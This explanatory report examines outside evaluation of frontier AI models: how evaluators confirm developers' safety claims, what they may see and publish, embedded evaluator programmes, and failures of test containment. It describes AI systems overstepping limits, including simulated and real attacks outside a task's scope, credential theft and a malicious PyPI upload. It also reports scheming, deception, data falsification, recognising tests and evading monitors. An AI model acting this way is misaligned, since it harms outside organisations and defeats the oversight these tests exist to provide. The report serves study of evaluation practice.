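In confirmation, an outside assessor checks the developer's own work. The assessor can rerun a test, examine whether it measures the right thing, or check the reasoning that leads from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe. A quiz about pathogens, for example, might measure only general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Rerunning a test can expose errors in how the developer ran it, which a review of the test's design would miss. A review of the whole argument can find a weak inference, but it relies on documents that describe how the safeguards should work and may not show how they perform under attack.

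Robustness means testing a claim by a different method. The outside evaluator chooses its own tests or attacks the safeguards as an adversary would. If its results agree with the developer's, the claim is more credible because two different methods are less likely to miss the same problem. Most of the outside testing that the public hears about is of this kind, including METR's work on time horizons and Apollo's on scheming.

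Supplementation adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A biologist may help design a test for the developer's own use without judging whether the model is safe. This help may be valuable, but it is not an independent check on the developer's conclusions.

The Forum thinks confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, but a model near one may also need robustness testing. It describes its members' existing practices and does not set a standard they must meet.

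OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of testing the company has used: independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on tasks from their own field. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to work through biological scenarios of their own with a version of the model that did not refuse harmful requests. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used these scores as part of its assessment for release.

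The clearest example of confirmation is the review of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI retrained the models itself to test whether a malicious user could raise their biological or cyber abilities to the High threshold. Few outside organisations could afford to repeat this work, so OpenAI gave reviewers its methods and results over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed the final training process in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

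This influence is documented, because OpenAI identified the advice and what it changed. Another documented case is the repairs OpenAI made in 2025 after AISI attacked its safeguards against biological misuse. In both cases, outsiders changed how OpenAI tested or protected a model. Cases in which outsiders changed whether a developer released a model are harder to find.

### Four cases

A system card that describes an outside test shows that the test took place and that the developer knew the result. Showing that the result affected the release would require either a statement from the developer about what it would otherwise have done or a record that plans changed after the finding. By that standard, the evidence in four prominent cases is weak.

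| Model | Outside finding | When the developer knew | What the developer decided | Did the finding change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Apollo advised against deploying an early checkpoint | Before release in May 2025 | Anthropic released a later version | Possibly |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI saw simulated attacks outside the task's scope; Apollo saw little misbehaviour but called this weak evidence | Before release on 3 September 2026 | OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards | No change named alongside the findings |
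| GPT-6.1 Astra | None cited for the decision | Not applicable | OpenAI shelved the planned October release | No; press reports attribute it to internal tests |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | External testing of its ability to do AI research | By release on 22 September 2026 | Anthropic released it | A mention in the card only |

The best-known case of an evaluator advising against deployment involved Claude Opus 4. Apollo tested an early checkpoint, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it publicly or internally. Anthropic disclosed the advice in the model's system card in May 2025. It attributed much of the problem to a fault it had since fixed, and released a later version.

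Anthropic did not release the checkpoint that Apollo had warned about, so in a narrow sense it followed the advice. But developers routinely retrain early checkpoints, and Anthropic might have fixed this one anyway. To show that Apollo's warning changed the outcome, one would need to know when Anthropic's own staff found the fault and whether they had planned to deploy the checkpoint before Apollo reported. The disclosure was still useful because the public learned that an evaluator had advised against release.

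### GPT-6 Astra: the threshold

The record for GPT-6 Astra is much fuller. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, based on internal evaluations over the previous few days and on "expert assessments". It did not name the experts or say whether they were outsiders.

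OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It had already raised the alarm and tightened its controls when it promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model's abilities.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives more detail on the slowdown. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the evidence about Astra and to the July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a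 test. Because the two came within weeks of each other, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the pause the threshold alone would have caused.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working exploits from known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during it. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

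This evidence closely fits the definition of Critical, and OpenAI had a commercial reason not to reach that conclusion. The designation delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that it was the first such designation for any model. Even so, OpenAI names no outside evaluator in its account of the evidence.

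Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports the finding of a large advance. Irregular gave the model security goals against current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no set route to success. Astra improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but solved none of the "Elite" ones. A model can meet OpenAI's definition without solving those, because the definition covers many well-protected systems, not the hardest possible target. Irregular's results may well have reassured OpenAI about its judgement, but that would not be evidence that Irregular changed it.

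In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and planned a later programme for defenders. It was still running a new round of automated red teaming when it announced this judgement, and it released the model two days later.

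### GPT-6 Astra: the outside findings

OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September. The card describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's own tests support this. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that they had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden systems in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models. Its monitor found serious misbehaviour 34 times with Astra and 73 times with Sol.

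AISI used a different method and got a less reassuring result. It simulated difficult hacking tests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra sometimes attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that others rely on. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside the test's scope and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. Other language models simulated every response Astra received, so the attacks reached no real system.

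When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled it out more clearly, the number fell to 2 of 500. In real work, however, people often leave such limits unstated. Astra often asked for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%).

OpenAI's and AISI's results are compatible because the two tests gave Astra different opportunities to misbehave. The forbidden targets in OpenAI's test were two planted services, and OpenAI warns that Astra's perfect record there is little evidence of how it would behave on other tasks. AISI's test found a failure that OpenAI's could not have shown. This is what the Frontier Model Forum means by robustness.

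A serious objection to AISI's result is that Astra may have attacked only when it was sure that nothing was real, which would make the result much weaker evidence of danger. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. AISI accepts this objection, but notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly decided that parts of a real environment were simulated before acting outside their scope. A model that attacks only when it believes it is in a test could therefore still attack a real system. AISI was still running follow-up experiments.

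Apollo had three days for its evaluation, two of them with fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra also showed signs of recognising a test in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of these signs and the short testing period, Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

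OpenAI thus had both sets of findings before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published the same day, repeats the claim of better alignment but omits AISI's and Apollo's findings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticised the launch announcement for the same omission. Socket is a security vendor with an interest in publicising threats to open-source software, but the criticism is fair. A customer who read only the summary would not have known that an independent test had found Astra attacking outsiders.

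In the summary, OpenAI does acknowledge that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because its written reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct and it can sometimes evade monitors when told to. OpenAI released it anyway because its own tests showed that Astra was more likely to respect restrictions. That reason is coherent, but it relies heavily on alignment tests whose results Apollo and AISI had given reason to treat cautiously.

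AISI published its own report on 28 September, 25 days after release. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The 29.2% need not conflict with the 12% in the system card, since the rate depends heavily on how the task is set up. The gap between Astra and Sol is more striking because it is at odds with OpenAI's claim that Astra stays within its limits better. Part of that gap may reflect skill, since a weaker model may attempt an attack and fail.

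Only the earlier findings could have affected the September release. OpenAI may have discussed them at length, but it does not name any changes it made in response when it reports them in the system card. The findings also do not show that releasing the model was a mistake, because OpenAI had added monitoring to stop unauthorised actions, and AISI's simulation did not measure how often that monitoring would have caught these attacks.

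### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

By contrast, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The news came on 28 September, the same day as AISI's report, and concerned the same general fault. AISI's work may have made OpenAI more alert to the problem, but Reuters attributes the decision to the company's own tests, and OpenAI had already known of AISI's earlier findings for at least 25 days.

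The case shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a model on safety grounds. If outside tests contributed to the decision, OpenAI could show this by publishing when each result arrived and what the advisory group recommended before and after it.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic cites external testing of the model's ability to do AI research. This ability matters because a model that speeds up AI research could shorten the time available to prepare for more dangerous models. The citation shows that Anthropic sought evidence beyond its own staff, but not that a worse result would have stopped the release.

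### Who should have the last word?

Developers have practical reasons for keeping the final decision. Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments can complement a company's safety processes and governance but not replace them. A developer's staff know the model and its training far better than outside assessors do. Few organisations can do this work well, their methods differ, and the lack of common standards makes their results hard to compare. Each assessor also sees only some of the evidence. Apollo looked at six test environments over three days, and AISI tested a narrow set of behaviours. If either had held a veto over Astra, it would have had to decide without evidence that OpenAI had.

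These are good reasons not to let one evaluator's score decide a release automatically, but weaker reasons to let the developer decide alone, because the developer controls some of the limits it cites. For example, OpenAI could have given Apollo more than three days. A company that gains from release is also badly placed to judge impartially whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, may narrow the gap in knowledge, but that access alone gives them no power over the decision.

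Critics reply that a developer can rewrite a voluntary threshold when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI had already changed its framework in April 2025, when it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, which may be sound reasoning, but the company wrote those criteria itself. It said it would handle the risk through other policies.

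The wording can also leave so much discretion that a developer has no need to rewrite it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, credits it with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that OpenAI doesn't say how confident it must be that safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". For example, OpenAI found that the safeguards for Astra "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but outsiders can't check that finding against a stated level of confidence.

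The critics are right about Anthropic's change in February 2026, which removed a promise to pause. Anthropic could withdraw the pledge on its own authority, and the evaluators testing its models had no power to enforce it. There is a serious case for the change, since a developer that pauses while its rivals continue may lose its influence over how the technology develops without making anyone safer. But rivals were always likely to continue, and a pledge to pause matters most when keeping it would mean losing the company's position.

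OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to relax its requirements quietly, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

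Voluntary thresholds can still influence a developer's decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed Astra's development under its own policy and said that this greatly hindered its research. It is less clear whether OpenAI fully followed the policy, which calls for a halt to development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI continued some of its work on Astra under stricter controls. It could argue that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, or that it had already specified the controls.

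OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was therefore revising its rules for Critical models while deciding whether to release a model that might be Critical. The new rules may well be stricter, since OpenAI says it wants to extend safeguards across the whole of training.

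## How much may an outside evaluator see and publish?

An outside evaluator can assess only what the developer shows it, and the public learns only what the evaluator may publish. A developer can give an evaluator deep access and still tightly control what it publishes. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it a version without safeguards and let it read the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Four months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access and agreed not to veto its findings.

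### Levels of access

Each deeper level of access lets an evaluator rule out more explanations for what it observes, but also exposes more that a thief or competitor could take.

| What the evaluator can use | What it can conclude | Added security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get from the model | Almost none |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past them | Whoever steals the login gets an unguarded model |
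| Reasoning traces | Whether the model wrote down a plan to cheat or a suspicion that it was in a test | A competitor could train its own model on them |
| Model internals | Whether activity inside the model points to something its words leave out | A stolen copy of the model is impossible to recall |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour or taught the model to hide it | Rivals could copy the methods |
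| Staff interviews | Why the developer made its choices, and which records to ask for | Staff may reveal more than the evaluator needs |

An evaluator needs no permission to use the public interface. METR sometimes tests models after release without the developer's involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Everything below the first row of the table depends on the developer's consent.

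In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys (credentials that let software use a model) and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. If the key had worked for a version without safeguards, they could have used abilities that the developer was withholding from the public.

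Developers have become more willing to share reasoning traces. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR read the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models.

Reasoning traces are less useful if a model can recognise a test without revealing this in what it writes. Apollo Research (2026) therefore wants evaluators to have white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also call for tests that examine more than a model's answers, and discuss how evaluators could run them remotely while protecting both sides' data.

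Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. A developer that sees them could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that any workable arrangement must protect the evaluator's tests as well as the developer's model.

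The length of an evaluator's access matters as much as its depth. Some evaluators get no access before release, others get less than a week, and some get more than 20 working days. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model and rerun the ones that went wrong, but the developer must support them for longer. Evaluators also need background information such as what data the model was trained on and how the developer's own tests turned out. Without it, they may misread their results or spend time on a problem the developer has already found.

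Miles Brundage and colleagues have proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels run from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. A high level means readers can rely heavily on the auditor's conclusion, which may be that the model is dangerous.

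### Testing before the model is finished

Most outside testing happens shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess the training run as well, because a test of the final checkpoint can miss risks that arise during training or internal use.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in autumn 2026 Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models in their research, including three that had finished training between July and October. A model that acts as an agent during internal use or testing can do damage even if the company never releases it, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed.

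Training can also hide a fault from later tests. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn not to cheat, or to cheat only where it isn't monitored. The final version could behave equally well in a test either way. An evaluator with the earlier checkpoints and the training records has a better chance of telling which happened, because they show how the model used to behave and what the developer rewarded.

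Apollo is trying this approach at OpenAI. It will assess four claims: (1) training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's intentions, (2) strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, (3) models have not attempted it during internal use, and (4) the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Testing the final checkpoint addresses the second claim and part of the fourth. The first and third require records that only the developer has.

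Apollo accepts that developers know their own training runs best, but argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that one evaluator can apply those skills at several companies. This works only if outside assessment becomes normal practice, which would also benefit Apollo.

Apollo suggests addressing secrecy by having an independent assessor examine the sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. That would protect the developer's methods, but readers would have to trust the assessor's judgement and independence.

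### The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Reuters and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe Anthropic's terms, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length.

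| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Systems covered | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams can use, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | At first, selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, and monitoring systems |
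| Right to publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no veto | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
| Permitted redactions | Narrow categories that Anthropic fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
| Response to redactions | METR may dispute them publicly without revealing the content | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
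| What staff say | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

The main difference is what the evaluator can see by default. METR's team at Anthropic can see what an employee in a similar job could see, with a few exclusions, while Apollo receives what OpenAI selects for the questions the two have agreed on. An evaluator with broad access is more likely to come across a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

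Anthropic withholds details of model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies and could leak them. It says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when a question requires it. METR's embedded team works separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its work.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the third tier, including METR, have access close to an employee's and similar publication rights. SecureBio is in the first tier, so it needs approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's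 August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after that review.

OpenAI's four evaluators have different terms and tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample the relevant checkpoints. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

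Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run. Under OpenAI's attestation rule, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring records or if OpenAI formally confirmed it. Otherwise Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, and explain how that limited its conclusions.

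The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a published report would make the mistake look like a finding. A formal attestation also puts OpenAI on record, which would make the statement harder for the company to retract. But interviews are most valuable when the records are missing or misleading, and in those cases Apollo would depend on OpenAI's consent. Employees might also hesitate to speak if a request for attestation could identify them.

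### What deep access found at Anthropic

METR's study of the pace of development at Anthropic gives the best view so far of what deep access can produce. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its report on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

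METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speedup came from using AI in research, because faster progress could leave less time to prepare for more dangerous models.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data Anthropic shared with it. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and efficiency, records of which staff had contributed to progress, and figures for spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

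METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

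METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It estimated that AI use accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considered that figure very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and made few contributions on its own.

The results from unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could have argued this. However, Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's higher figure includes newer models, and 1.7 is well inside its confidence interval, so METR largely confirmed what the company had said.

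METR also had enough access to discount some of the evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers, and faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Progress may also have been unusually slow during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. But METR thinks it could be underestimating the acceleration if AI takes over more research tasks.

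METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in its final assessment. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so a shorter study might have reached a different answer.

### What the redactions removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did.

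Readers can follow the argument from benchmark scores, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the redactions also limited the more detailed estimates of acceleration METR could give. The public therefore can't check the evidence on whether the acceleration will continue, which may be the most important question in the study.

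METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. This is a significant demand because METR's researchers disagreed about parts of the evidence, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it. An outside expert with the full report might reasonably have reached another conclusion. METR also depended on help from Anthropic, as the two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely collected data, carried out analysis and commented on the work.

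METR had deeper access in November than in its earlier reviews, but readers could check less of the result. In its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR (2025) noted that much of the company's evidence was in the public version. For the joint study of four developers in early 2026, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

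McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. The argument is serious, because a full account of what had doubled Anthropic's pace would interest every rival. But the same argument would justify withholding almost any informative detail about the causes of progress, and Anthropic alone decided how far to take it.

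The study also only partly tested whether Anthropic would accept an unwelcome finding, because McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and evidence of rapid progress may have appealed to investors as the company prepared to go public. Still, the result was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

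A government could let more people see the full evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the unredacted report. Officials could then check METR's reasoning without competitors seeing the details, as long as the officials could keep them secure.

### Are the embedded programmes enough?

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and expects some problems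 to be in material it never reaches.

Krell is right that six people can't vouch for everything a large developer does, but they can answer a narrower question well. In March 2026 a single METR employee reported several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring after three weeks of attacking part of it, and in October a pair from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Such a team's findings deserve weight, but the absence of findings about systems it had no time to examine deserves very little. Krell would still rather have the programme than not, and wants more evaluators as models become more capable.

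John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, was more enthusiastic, calling the announcement the best news he had seen all week. He argued that a model going out of control is a business risk, so oversight also serves the company. That gives a developer a reason to grant evaluators access, but a weaker reason to let them publish their findings.

The main complaint against OpenAI is that its terms do not meet Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz, who makes this complaint, welcomes the four evaluators as good choices but reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and does not mention the pledge.

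Judging by the published terms, the complaint is justified. OpenAI says assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Security specialists often recommend limiting access this way, because people can't leak information they never had. But an evaluator with an employee's access could follow an unexpected lead into another system, whereas Apollo may have to ask OpenAI first. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could widen access later.

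According to Reuters, both developers had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For instance, a new training method may explain both why a model performs well and why it has become harder to monitor. No redaction rule can then fully protect the secret and fully inform the public, so who decides what to redact matters a great deal. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

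### The dismissals at OpenAI

Private interviews help only if staff feel able to speak. By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal, whose sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* says the early reports did not identify the information or the organisation.

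Korbak then named METR. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact when staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days in its offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

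Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

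OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to argue the individual cases in public. It also said that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement.

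Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute. The researchers may not know everything OpenAI found, and OpenAI may have a good reason to keep personnel matters private. But OpenAI's accusation is too vague for outsiders to check, and the three researchers have described in some detail what they understand to have happened.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR the following month. The effect on staff is harder to observe. Even if all three dismissed employees broke clear rules, colleagues who don't know what the offence was may avoid saying anything useful to an evaluator. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the three cases by publishing written rules on what employees may tell embedded evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

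## What happens when the evaluator's own test environment fails?

A developer that gives an outside evaluator an unguarded model relies on containment, the technical limits that keep the model's actions inside the test environment. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that containment had failed in tests run by Irregular and their models had broken into real organisations' systems. In July, agents in a test at AISI also acted against real people, and OpenAI's models escaped from one of the company's own tests and attacked Hugging Face.

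### The Irregular incidents

One failure occurred in the scenario where a malicious employee wants data from a company's production database. Irregular invented a name for the company and gave the model that name, along with the simulated target's internal network addresses. Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but this time it missed a little-known domain.

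The test machines had a working internet connection. Anthropic had told its models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's models had the same false information.

In the vast majority of runs, the model attacked only the simulated company. But in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its target, found the real domain and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. The site lacked several common protections, and Irregular says it was easy for most frontier models to exploit.

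Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal Anthropic research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

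OpenAI (2026) reports that its model exploited a website with the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta said its model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google disclosed an incident after three other developers had.

| Developer | Model | When it happened | How the developer learned of it | Disclosure |
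|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Found the records in August | September |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | From April | Found all three incidents by 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Not named | Not given | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, according to The Information | Not given | Not given | 5 August |

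Anthropic began looking on 23 July because OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It stopped its cyber evaluations the same day, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Irregular had not known about the open connection in its own environment until Anthropic, its customer, reported it.

Irregular says all the disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Both could be right if Irregular means that every case depended on the same open connection. But a mistake in choosing one company name can't explain an attack through a public software registry, and Irregular says little about that attack in its post-mortem.

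### Did the models know the targets were real?

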